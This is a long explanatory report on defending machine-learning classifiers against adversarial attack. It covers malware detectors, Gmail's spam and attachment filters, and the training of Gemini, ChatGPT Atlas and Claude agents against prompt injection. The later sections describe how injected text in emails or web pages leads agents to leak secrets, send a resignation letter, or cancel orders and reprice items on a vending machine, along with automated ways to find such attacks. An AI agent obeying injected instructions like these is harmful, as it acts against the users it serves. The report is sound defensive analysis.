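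The deployment figures are now out of date. In July 2025, Microsoft's product documentation still listed "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among the cloud models that assess suspicious files. But the same sentence appears in an older Microsoft post, from when the product was called Defender ATP, so the company may have carried the wording over. Defender probably still uses monotonic models, but it is unknown how many it runs or what they catch.

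### Removing the evidence

An attacker who can't outweigh the malicious features with benign ones can try to remove them. In the toy example, removing the packer lowers the monotonic score from 82% to 38%, and the ransomware gets through. Real attackers might find another way to do what a suspicious library does. Incer and colleagues accept that this is probably possible and aim only to make evasion difficult enough to deter attackers.

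Herzog and colleagues also leave removal and disguise out of their threat model, although they acknowledge that attackers can do both. They found no successful attacks, but that result therefore applies only to additions. A buyer who hears that nobody has evaded a monotonic detector should ask whether anyone tried removing features.

Packers hide a program's contents, so a scanner that doesn't run the program may see few malicious features. A monotonic model can count the packer itself as suspicious, as Incer and colleagues do, but legitimate software uses packers too, so giving this feature much weight would cause false alarms.

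### Hardening a filter that needs constant retraining

Monotonic classifiers become less accurate over time, as other classifiers do. Incer and colleagues trained one on data up to November 2013. Its detection rate fell from 62% on files from just after that date to 36% on files from June 2014, while its false-alarm rate roughly doubled. The ordinary classifier's detection rate fell from 74% to 47%. Antivirus companies therefore retrain often, and Microsoft has described training its Defender models daily.

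Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argues that carefully supervising a model and hardening it against deception makes it worse at detecting new malware. Rapid automatic retraining is also risky, because attackers supply some of the data. Parikh (2018), in *Protecting the Protector*, describes a 2017 attack on Microsoft in which the attackers guessed some of the main features its models used and sent in fake reports, which ended up in the training data. Microsoft had to build further models, with additional features, to filter out the fakes.

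Adversarial training makes the conflict worse, because a company needs fresh attacks each time it retrains. In *Leveraging the Dark Side*, the security company CrowdStrike describes software that generates them automatically. It can add a megabyte of random English words, or sections of clean code, to working malware, and can quickly produce millions of altered samples to harden the company's classifiers. This helps only if the samples resemble those attackers will use, and *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) warns that adversarial training can weaken a detector against other attacks.

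A monotonic constraint doesn't depend on the attacks in the training data. The training software imposes it each time the model is trained, so the guarantee holds after each update. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, no attack succeeded against the monotonic detectors over 30 months of updates.

The same study tested whether ordinary detectors can learn from attacks while in use. Each month, simulated analysts labelled the 400 apps that the detector was least sure about, and the detector trained on them. The attacker altered every malicious app until it passed as harmless. The training helped some detectors a lot. Attacks on the unconstrained version of MalSets succeeded about 97% of the time when it never trained on altered apps and 25% when it did. But its F1 score fell from 48.1 to 36.7. When the attacker kept altering apps until the detector was too confident about them for them to be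 sent to an analyst, the score fell to 30.3.

MalSets stayed at 38.4 throughout, which is about ten points worse than the unconstrained version if nobody attacks and two to eight points better if every malware author uses a white-box attack. Most real filters face something in between, which is a good reason to run both kinds.

### Reading words that spammers have disguised

Spammers also misspell words, replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, and insert invisible characters. A person can still read the message, but a classifier may not recognise the words. Before a model classifies text, a *text vectoriser* turns it into numbers. Common vectorisers, such as SentencePiece, split words into pieces from a fixed list, and one odd character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

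*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a vectoriser that Google built to handle this. It needs no list of words. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's standard code number as 24 binary digits, making 384 in all. A small neural network then compresses these into 256 numbers. Replacing one letter changes at most 24 of the 384 digits, but inserting a letter shifts all the later ones, so the digits alone handle insertions poorly.

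The network learns to handle such changes from pairs of words, drawn from 157 languages and from copies with random deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps. Training moves the numbers for two versions of the same word closer together and those for different words further apart, so "invoice" and "invioce" should end up with similar numbers. Lookalike letters have unrelated codes (the Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic one is 1072), so the resemblance doesn't show in the codes, but the network can still treat a word containing a lookalike as a familiar word with one letter replaced.

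In a laboratory test on a news classifier, three published character-altering attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on average with RETVec and 71.3% with SentencePiece. They succeeded 45.6% of the time with RETVec without its trained network, so almost all the protection came from reading characters directly. Training on random typos helped against accidental typos but hardly at all against deliberate attacks, much as Goodfellow and colleagues found when training image classifiers with random noise. The attacks predate RETVec, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

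Google announced in November 2023 that it had added RETVec to Gmail's spam filter. It reported that the spam detection rate had risen by 38%, false positives had fallen by 19.4%, and the model's use of TPUs, Google's AI processors, had fallen by 83%.

In an evaluation on Google's production data, Bursztein and colleagues found that RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the older version of the filter would have missed. This raised the overall detection rate by only about 0.51 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 0.80%, which implies that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That is still a large improvement for a filter that already caught nearly all spam. Google doesn't report the gain on deliberately disguised spam separately from the gain on ordinary spam.

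RETVec is unusual because the more robust system was also cheaper and more accurate. Under the break-even rule, such a defence is worth adopting even if nobody attacks, because it adds no cost for prevented losses to offset. The saving comes partly from RETVec's smaller size. In the researchers' tests, the SentencePiece version needed about 8 million parameters to store its list of 32,000 pieces, while RETVec's network has 230,000 parameters. Google could also shrink the classifier that processes RETVec's output.

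The 83% figure somewhat overstates the saving, since RETVec can do part of its work on CPUs instead of TPUs. In a CPU-only speed test, it finished sooner than SentencePiece but used more than four times as much total CPU time.

RETVec has no special protection against padding, because padding uses correctly spelled harmless words, which RETVec handles best. It also does not stop a spammer from rewriting the message in different words.

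### Training on attacks that keep changing

Malicious web traffic is harder to recognise, because an attacker can write the same harmful request in many ways. Starosta, Allen and Varma (2025), in *Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity*, warn that attackers can now use AI to produce new variants faster than people can respond. They use a form of adversarial training in which attacking and defending models train together. Microsoft trained the classifier, and NVIDIA made it fast enough to check live traffic.

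On ordinary processors, each request took 1,240 milliseconds, which is far too slow for a filter that must classify traffic before letting it through. Moving to an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for AI, cut this to 17.8 milliseconds, and further engineering cut it to 7.7. The change of hardware accounted for more than 99% of the time saved. Adversarial training contributed nothing to the speedup, and a conventionally trained classifier of the same design would have sped up just as much.

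There is less evidence that the system is robust. Starosta and colleagues report more than 95% detection accuracy on adversarial benchmarks, but they don't describe the attacks, compare the classifier with one trained normally, or give a false-alarm rate. The missing false-alarm rate matters most because the system can handle over 130 requests a second, or about 11 million a day. If almost all of them were legitimate, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean blocking about 11,000 legitimate requests a day.

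The November 2025 announcement says the work "will enable Microsoft to deploy" the classifier but names no product or date. It is therefore evidence of a plan, and it is unknown whether the classifier has shipped.

### Starting from what is cheap to change

Each of these defences targets a change that attackers can make easily. Malware authors can add harmless content more easily than they can remove what makes the malware work. Spammers can misspell words and still be understood, and attackers can rewrite a malicious request without changing its effect. A monotonic classifier makes added content useless to the attacker, and RETVec makes altered spelling less useful. Adversarial training offers less certainty because the model is trained on only a sample of the possible rewrites.

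The same reasoning applies to malware detectors in general. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two ways to guarantee robustness: using only features that attackers can't easily change, or combining a monotonic classifier with features that they can only increase. It also proves that any detector robust under a given threat model can be interpreted as a monotonic one, once its features have been suitably processed.

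A team choosing a defence can therefore begin by identifying which of the model's inputs an attacker could easily add, remove or disguise, as Incer and colleagues did. If the easy changes all go in one direction, running a monotonic model beside the existing one is a strong option. If they leave the meaning clear to a human reader, a different encoding may help and could even save money. Adversarial training suits changes that fit neither description, but the team should plan for new attacks at every retraining. It also suits models with many possible answers, such as the one that sorts Gmail attachments by file type, because they have no single "malicious" score for a monotonic constraint to protect.

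## A worked case: protecting the model that sorts Gmail attachments

The team that tried adversarial training on Magika, the model that sorts Gmail attachments by file type, chose a different defence, although adversarial training seems well suited to the model. The decision is unusually well documented because Nasr and colleagues published the attack, the five defences they rejected and the one that now runs in Gmail.

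### Why Gmail needs to know a file's type

Magika reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. It then estimates how likely the file is to be a PDF, a Windows program, JavaScript or another type. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe the first public version, which recognised 113 types. Its weights were about 1 MB, and it took about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor. Because Magika always reads the same amount, a huge file takes hardly longer than a small one.

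A malware scanner designed for Office documents catches more Office malware than a general scanner does, but it is too slow to run on every attachment. Gmail therefore checks each file for the signatures of known malware, identifies its type, and sends it to a suitable scanner. Older tools identify types with handwritten rules, which a single extra space can defeat. Google's *Magika* (2024) reports that replacing such rules with a model let the company scan 11% more files with its specialised document scanners.

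The drawback is that the scanners now depend on the sorter. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that looks for the wrong things. To bypass the PDF scanner, however good it is, an attacker only has to fool a 1 MB model that wasn't designed to resist attacks. Misrouting a file removes the best check on it but may leave others. The slides for *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free* describe several scanners, a decision engine that weighs their results, and sandboxes that supplement the scanners when needed.

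Fratantonio and colleagues at Google warned that attackers could use Magika's public weights to find small changes that would fool it, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Google still adopted Magika in Gmail, alongside older file-type tools, because it was more accurate on many important file types.

### What the attack showed

Gmail was running the same weights that Google had published, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. The researchers confirmed the match by sending files through Gmail and checking that it behaved like the public model.

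Their test set had 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. Many of those files might no longer have opened, so the researchers repeated the attack on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript, and changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works. This realisable attack needed 13 changed bytes to succeed 90% of the time, and with more changes it always succeeded. The researchers didn't check that malware still did its damage, except in the files they used against Gmail itself.

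Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even when the file is several megabytes. Thirteen bytes is about 0.8% of what it reads, which is in line with attacks on other kinds of model.

The demonstration against Gmail was much narrower. The researchers used one malicious PDF that popular antivirus products didn't detect, so the signature check was not an obstacle. They removed the .pdf extension because Gmail appears to send any file with that extension to its PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. They also had to fool the older file-type tools. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

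Removing the extension makes the attack less useful, because the victim's computer may not know how to open the file. The file opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to put the extension back. The 90% figure is for Magika alone. The Gmail test used a single PDF, so it can't establish a success rate for Gmail as a whole, only that fooling Magika can be enough to get malware delivered.

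### Giving Gmail a different model from the public one

Withdrawing the public model would not have helped, since anyone could have kept a copy. It was also popular, with more than a million downloads a month according to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). The team instead looked for a private model for Gmail that would resist transfer attacks. They assumed the attacker knows the public model, the training code and the design of the defence, and can collect similar files to train substitutes. Only the private model's weights, its exact training data and any random choices or keys stay secret.

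The simplest option was to retrain the same model with a new random seed, which changes its starting weights and the order of its training data. This cut the success rate of an attacker who changed ten bytes, using one substitute model as a guide, from 90% to 35%. But attackers can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes exploit what the models have in common, so they are more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen. As the number of substitutes grew, the attack became almost as effective as one that used the real weights.

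Training substitutes doesn't take very much computing power. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika in just under seven days on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. Ten substitutes would take about ten weeks on that machine, or a week on ten such machines. An attacker could probably stop training much sooner, because Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data.

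Next, the team gave the private model a different architecture, changing the number and size of its layers. Attacks that relied on the public model alone then needed more changes. Attackers could again improve their results by training substitutes with various architectures, but this didn't guarantee success.

The third idea was to hide which bytes the model reads. The private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from three places that could be up to a few hundred bytes away from the public model's. This hindered an attacker with one substitute model. An attacker who trained as many as 4,096 substitutes, each reading from different places, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce this work by sending in test files with their contents shifted by different amounts, using the results to narrow down the secret positions, and training substitutes only for the likely ones.

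### Why the team rejected adversarial training

The first three defences hardly affected accuracy on ordinary files, but adversarial training lowered it. The researchers trained the private model on a mixture of unaltered files and files altered to fool the public model. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary files and what it would mean for a service that handles a million of them a day.

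| Budget used in training | Clean accuracy | Files misidentified per day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 10,000 | |
| 10 bytes | 97% | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 15 bytes | below 90% | more than 100,000 | more than 90,000 |

A drop of two percentage points in accuracy triples the number of mistakes. Most of the extra 20,000 misrouted files would be harmless, and sending a holiday photo to the wrong scanner does little damage. But if 1% of the files were malicious and mistakes were equally likely for malicious and harmless files, 200 more malicious files a day would go to the wrong scanner, even if nobody attacked the model. Google uses Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week, and the same drop would add two billion mistakes for every 100 billion files.

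The real figures for Gmail would differ because the test set contains equal numbers of every file type, unlike people's email. The original Magika had an F1 score of 100% on PDFs but only 92% on Markdown, a simple text format. Fratantonio and colleagues advise users to weight the results by the mix of files they receive. If most attachments are types that the model identifies accurately, the loss could be much smaller than in the table.

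Gmail would have gained little in return for the lost accuracy. The trained models resisted changes within their budget, but attacks that exceeded it soon succeeded almost every time, and attackers have no reason to stop at ten bytes. In terms of the break-even rule, the defence definitely lowers clean accuracy and stops almost no extra attacks by anyone willing to change a few more bytes. Attackers could also train their substitute models in the same way.

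This is weaker evidence against adversarial training in general. The standard method trains on attacks generated against the model being trained, while this version used attacks generated against the public model, whose weights stayed fixed. The standard method might have produced a more robust model, but it would have required more computation and probably reduced accuracy at least as much. The researchers treated their version as a baseline and didn't pursue it further.

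### Making the two models' gradients differ

The last defence they rejected changes the public model instead of the private one. It comes from *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022), which studied companies that run a large image classifier on their servers and publish a smaller version for phones. An attacker with the phone version needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries to fool the server version.

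Attacks transfer well between such models because their gradients are similar: a change that raises one model's loss tends to raise the other's. Hong and colleagues therefore proposed *similarity unpairing*, which trains the public model a little further to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xe}}\big(f_{\text{public}}(x),\,y\big) + \lambda\, C\big(x,\,y,\,f_{\text{private}},\,f_{\text{public}}\big)$$

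The first term is the usual loss, which keeps the public model accurate. The second, C, measures how closely the two models' gradients match for the input x with label y, and λ sets its weight. For Magika, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ten passes through the data were enough, and the public model stayed about as accurate as before.

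Unpairing made attacks less effective when the attacker had only the public model. But an attacker who knows the method can produce more unpaired copies and search for changes that fool them all. With more copies, attacks needed far fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate.

The method also suits a company that has not yet released its model's weights. But Google had already released the weights Gmail was using, so it needed a new private model regardless of how it changed the next public one.

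### Scrambling the file with a secret key

The defence Gmail adopted hides the preprocessing, as the third attempt did, but with a secret that has far more possible values. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks under a secret key. AES normally scrambles each block for 10 to 14 rounds, but Gmail's version applies only one round to each of the 96 blocks in Magika's input. The private model learns to identify file types from the scrambled bytes.

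In a standard round, the cipher combines the block with the key, replaces each byte according to a fixed table, rearranges the bytes and mixes them in groups of four. Changing one byte of the file therefore changes four bytes of the model's input, and their new values depend on the key.

Suppose an attacker discovers that changing one byte of a PDF from 32 to 127 raises the public model's score for "plain text". In Gmail, the same change produces four new bytes that the attacker can't predict, and there is no particular reason for the private model to associate them with plain text. The attacker can train a substitute model with a made-up key, but it will learn to recognise different scrambled patterns from those the private model recognises. Guessing the real key is hopeless because even the shortest AES keys have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

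One round would be far too weak to keep a message secret from someone who could study the scrambled text, but here the attacker never sees that text and can at most observe what Gmail does with the file.

The model can still classify files because the same 16 bytes always scramble to the same result. If many PDFs open with identical bytes, the model can learn the scrambled version of that opening. More rounds reduced accuracy significantly, as did another way of using AES in which each block's result also depends on the blocks before it. The researchers suspect that the defence works for Magika because file types differ so clearly from one another, and that it might reduce accuracy much more on a task with subtler patterns.

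Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, partly because modern server processors often have a built-in instruction for exactly one round of AES. The model itself takes about 5 milliseconds per file, according to Google's *Magika* page on GitHub. For every 100 billion files, the defence would therefore add at most 28 hours of processor time to roughly 139,000. Maintenance is probably the larger burden, since Google now has to train and test a private model as well as the public one.

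### How much protection remains

To test the defence, the researchers simulated a well-resourced attacker who trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key and random seed, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. This attacker succeeded only about 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. The fairest comparison is with the first white-box test, in which changing five bytes succeeded 90% of the time. Some of the remaining successes may not be due to transfer, because changing 50 bytes at random also causes mistakes.

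An attacker who sent five different malicious files would raise the chance of getting at least one past Magika to 67%, assuming the attempts were independent. Any file that got through would still have to evade Gmail's other checks.

Attackers can also test their changes directly on the real system instead of using substitutes. The researchers acknowledge that this can succeed more often than relying on transfer. Scrambling was not designed to stop such attacks, so Gmail would also need a system-level defence, such as the query monitoring that Eykholt and colleagues tested.

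The defence offers no protection if both the key and the weights leak, because the attacker then has everything needed for a white-box attack. A leak of the weights alone might be nearly as bad. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*. They attacked the defence from *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), which shuffles an image's pixels under a secret key before classifying it. Using the model's weights but not the key, they trained a replacement for the secret step and used it to reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero. Their own keyed defence kept about 35% accuracy against the same kind of attack, so the result depends on the scrambling method. The tests on Magika assumed that both the weights and the key stay secret.

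### The objection that this relies on a secret

Security engineers distrust defences that depend on hiding how a system works. Their usual standard is Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Gmail's defence follows this principle in one respect, since the method is public and the researchers released its code.

But this key is harder to manage than an ordinary encryption key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, requires that a secret be easy for the defender to replace and that attackers be unable to extract it by querying the system. The hidden byte positions failed the second requirement. The AES key probably does better, because it has so many possible values and Gmail reveals so little about each file, but nobody has proved that queries can't extract useful information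 about it.

The key meets the first condition less well. A model trained on files scrambled with one key can't read files scrambled with another, so changing the key requires retraining the model. Training the original Magika took about a week on a desktop computer. Google has far more computing power and could keep a spare model ready, but replacing the key will still be slower than changing a password.

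Nasr and colleagues reply that they aimed to make Magika hard enough to attack that it was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They did not aim to make it immune, which researchers have failed to do for any such model in more than a decade. They also point out that relying on small secrets is normal in security. Operating systems, for example, place programs at random memory addresses to make bugs harder to exploit.

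Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw a similar distinction in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that secrecy can make an attacker's work harder, and object mainly to relying on it as the primary protection. Gmail's use of a secret is defensible by this standard because it has other layers of protection. A company whose only protection was keyed scrambling would have a much weaker case.

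It is harder to judge whether the team achieved its goal. The number of substitutes gives some idea of the effort an attacker needs. If each of the 512 substitutes took as long to train as the original Magika, training them all would take almost ten years on one desktop computer, or a week on 512 computers. But the researchers did not compare this with the effort needed to evade Gmail's signature checks or specialised scanners. Magika is plausibly no longer the weakest part, but the published tests don't establish this.

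### What publishing the model changed

Publishing Magika made the white-box attack possible, and training a separate model for Gmail before the release would have been safer. Even retraining with a new random seed would have hindered the simplest attacks, and it would have taken only one more training run with no loss of accuracy. Keyed scrambling gives stronger protection, and the researchers conclude that once the private model uses it, having the public one no longer helps an attacker.

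Hall and colleagues also argue that openness helped, because it let researchers study a real system and fix it. They describe this as a long-standing argument for transparency in security, but Magika only partly supports it. All the researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, and the Gmail team gave them permission in advance and helped with the tests, so they might well have found the same weakness in a secret model.

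The fix protects Gmail but not the many other users of the public model. Google's announcement of version 1.0 lists support for more than 200 file types and a faster engine, but no protection against adversarial examples. Anyone who relies on the public version to route suspicious files should assume that attackers can choose its output. These users could train their own keyed version with the published code, but Google has not released the training data, so they would first have to collect millions of files.

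## Training AI assistants and browser agents against prompt injection

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use adversarial training for AI assistants, although it reduced the Gmail attachment sorter's accuracy too much and added too little protection. These assistants are mass-market consumer products. They need protection because they read text from strangers and can act in their users' accounts.

### How an email can take over an assistant

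When a user asks an assistant to summarise their unread emails, the assistant calls a tool to fetch them, and the text of the emails joins the user's request in the model's input. If one email contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger, the model may obey it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

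Defences that suit filters are little help for assistants and browser agents. An assistant couldn't summarise an email that had been scrambled like a Gmail attachment, and a monotonic constraint doesn't fit a model that produces sentences and actions instead of a score.

More capable models haven't solved prompt injection either. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. General ability improved greatly over that time, but resistance to prompt injection did not. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

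### Attacking Gemini automatically

Google first needed a way to produce many strong attacks. Its researchers built scenarios in which an attacker tries to steal a passport number, a social security number or a password reset code by getting Gemini to send an email or edit a shared calendar event. For each scenario they wrote 2,000 simulated conversations, with a different secret in each.

The attacker has to find one piece of text that works across these conversations without knowing what any of them contains. An attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the right function with the right secret. The attack success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which the attacker's best text works. At a rate of 50%, an attacker who emailed the same text to thousands of people could expect to steal secrets from half of those whose assistants read it, if their conversations contained such a secret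 and nothing else stopped the attack.

Three automated methods search for this text:

- *Actor-Critic* uses one model to write candidate instructions and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely each candidate makes Gemini to call the attacker's function.
- *Beam Search* starts with a plain request and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that raise the same probability. The result usually looks like gibberish.
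- *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) sees only Gemini's responses. It favours candidates whose responses are close, character by character, to the function call the attacker wants.

In every scenario, at least one attack method succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to find. Released versions of Gemini have further protections, which were not part of these tests.

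The researchers then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. One was a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text. Even when the filter was strict enough to reject 1% of harmless content, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A warning placed after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information, was one of the simplest defences and one of the most effective. In the calendar scenario, the TAP attack succeeded only 10.8% of the time against this warning, even when the attack could adapt to it.

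### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

The training procedure reuses both the attacks and the warning. It has four steps.

First, the researchers generated a large set of realistic conversations with many tools, topics and kinds of private information. If every example had involved a passport number and an email, the model might have learned to protect only passport numbers in emails.

Second, they inserted attacks. Each of the three search methods finds only a handful of successful attacks, so the researchers gave these to another model as examples and told it to adapt them to new situations. This produced many thousands of successful attacks in a wide range of styles.

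Third, they needed a correct response to each attack. They added the warning to the conversation, ran the model again and kept the responses in which the attack failed. Another model, which did not see the untrusted text, then checked each response against the user's request. If the user had asked for a summary, for example, a response that sent an email to a stranger would not match the request. The researchers kept only responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user wanted.

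Finally, Google fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with these responses. In effect, the model learned to respond as if the warning had been there. Because the responses stayed close to what the model would normally write, the training was less likely to damage its other abilities. Google also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and so doesn't need an example response for each attack.

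The fine-tuning differed from standard adversarial training mainly in using attacks prepared in advance instead of new ones for every batch.

### What the training achieved

The researchers ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5 with no defences around the model. The table shows how often the most effective text from each attack method extracted a passport number. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

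| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the percentage-point drop in the average of the six rates, from 89% to 42%.

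The average overstates the model's robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever method works best. The best method's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best text in each Gemini 2.5 scenario, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed for Gemini 2.0.

Training worked much better against attacks written in gibberish than against those in ordinary language. Beam Search failed completely on the calendar, a tool the model had never seen in training, but resistance to TAP mostly didn't carry over to it. All three attack methods had also helped generate the training data, so the table doesn't show how well the model would resist a new kind of attack.

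The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made the reduction smaller. A version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attacks would have been a better comparison.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. The researchers collected 1,799 prompts containing text that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that weren't in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, but TAP could still find a text that worked 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

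Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. Google presents this as evidence for combining defences, and the combination beat either defence alone. But the warning alone had already cut the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so adversarial training lowered it by at most another 4.6 percentage points.

Because the warning is a blanket instruction, it could stop an assistant from sharing private information even when the user wants it to, for example by sending a passport number to a travel agent. The researchers also suspect that the warning may do worse against attacks with several steps than in their simple tests, where the attacker needs just one extra function call.

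### Whether ordinary performance suffered

Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training needn't make a model noticeably worse at other tasks. Their only published evidence is that an adversarially trained preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models of the time by scoring 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers.

That rules out a large drop in performance but not a modest one. The same model might have scored higher without adversarial training, and nobody outside Google can tell because the paper doesn't compare versions with and without it. A chat leaderboard is also a poor test of the most likely side effect, that an assistant becomes suspicious of harmless instructions. For example, if a user asks the assistant to deal with a colleague's email that says "please send the slides to Maria," it might wrongly refuse to send them.

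Google included the attack data when training a major product and kept its usual process for choosing the final model. It probably would not have done so if its internal tests had shown serious damage. This evidence is indirect, but for a commercial model it may be more informative than the leaderboard score.

An assistant would plausibly lose less accuracy than the tiny Gmail attachment sorter did, because a large language model has far more capacity and an instruction to email a stranger usually has little to do with the user's request.

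### OpenAI's automated attackers

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and visit pages for its user. The agent may encounter hostile text in any web page, document or calendar invitation. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent to resist such attacks.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again, several times if necessary. Outsiders can't refine their attacks as effectively because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

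In one attack this system found, a malicious email tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while working on the task and sends the resignation letter. Other attacks unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps. Google's tests involved only a single extra function call, so they didn't cover attacks this long.

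When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. It also uses these attacks to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the model. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. This is a clear case of adoption, but OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

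OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) later described a stronger attacker, a model trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to read any email. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods, so this is closer to standard adversarial training than Google's prepared set of attacks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released to the public, but it keeps GPT-Red internal.

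In a copy of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. After practising on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it also got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

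OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in content succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The second figure is more relevant to email assistants, because hostile text in an email is an attack of this kind.

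For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the share of hidden attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold drop in the attack success rate. However, the same line of automated attackers generated both the training and test attacks.

An outside test found a smaller gain. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, roughly a threefold reduction.

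The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's test of hidden attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6, Luna was the most robust at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Anthropic reports results for another set of Gray Swan attacks in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document published with the model. On those attacks, Sol was the most robust at 20.0% within 15 attempts, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%.

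OpenAI says that ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it checked for unnecessary refusals, but its account doesn't give the scores, so its evidence on this point is no stronger than Google's.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic also trains its Claude models by reinforcement learning, putting prompt injections into simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. When it introduced Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each task. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The company warned that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

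Later models resisted almost all of these attacks, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to find new ones and built a harder test with 129 scenarios. The table gives results from the Opus 5 system card for models that write out their reasoning before acting. Each attack had ten attempts per scenario.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, strongest safeguards |
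|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

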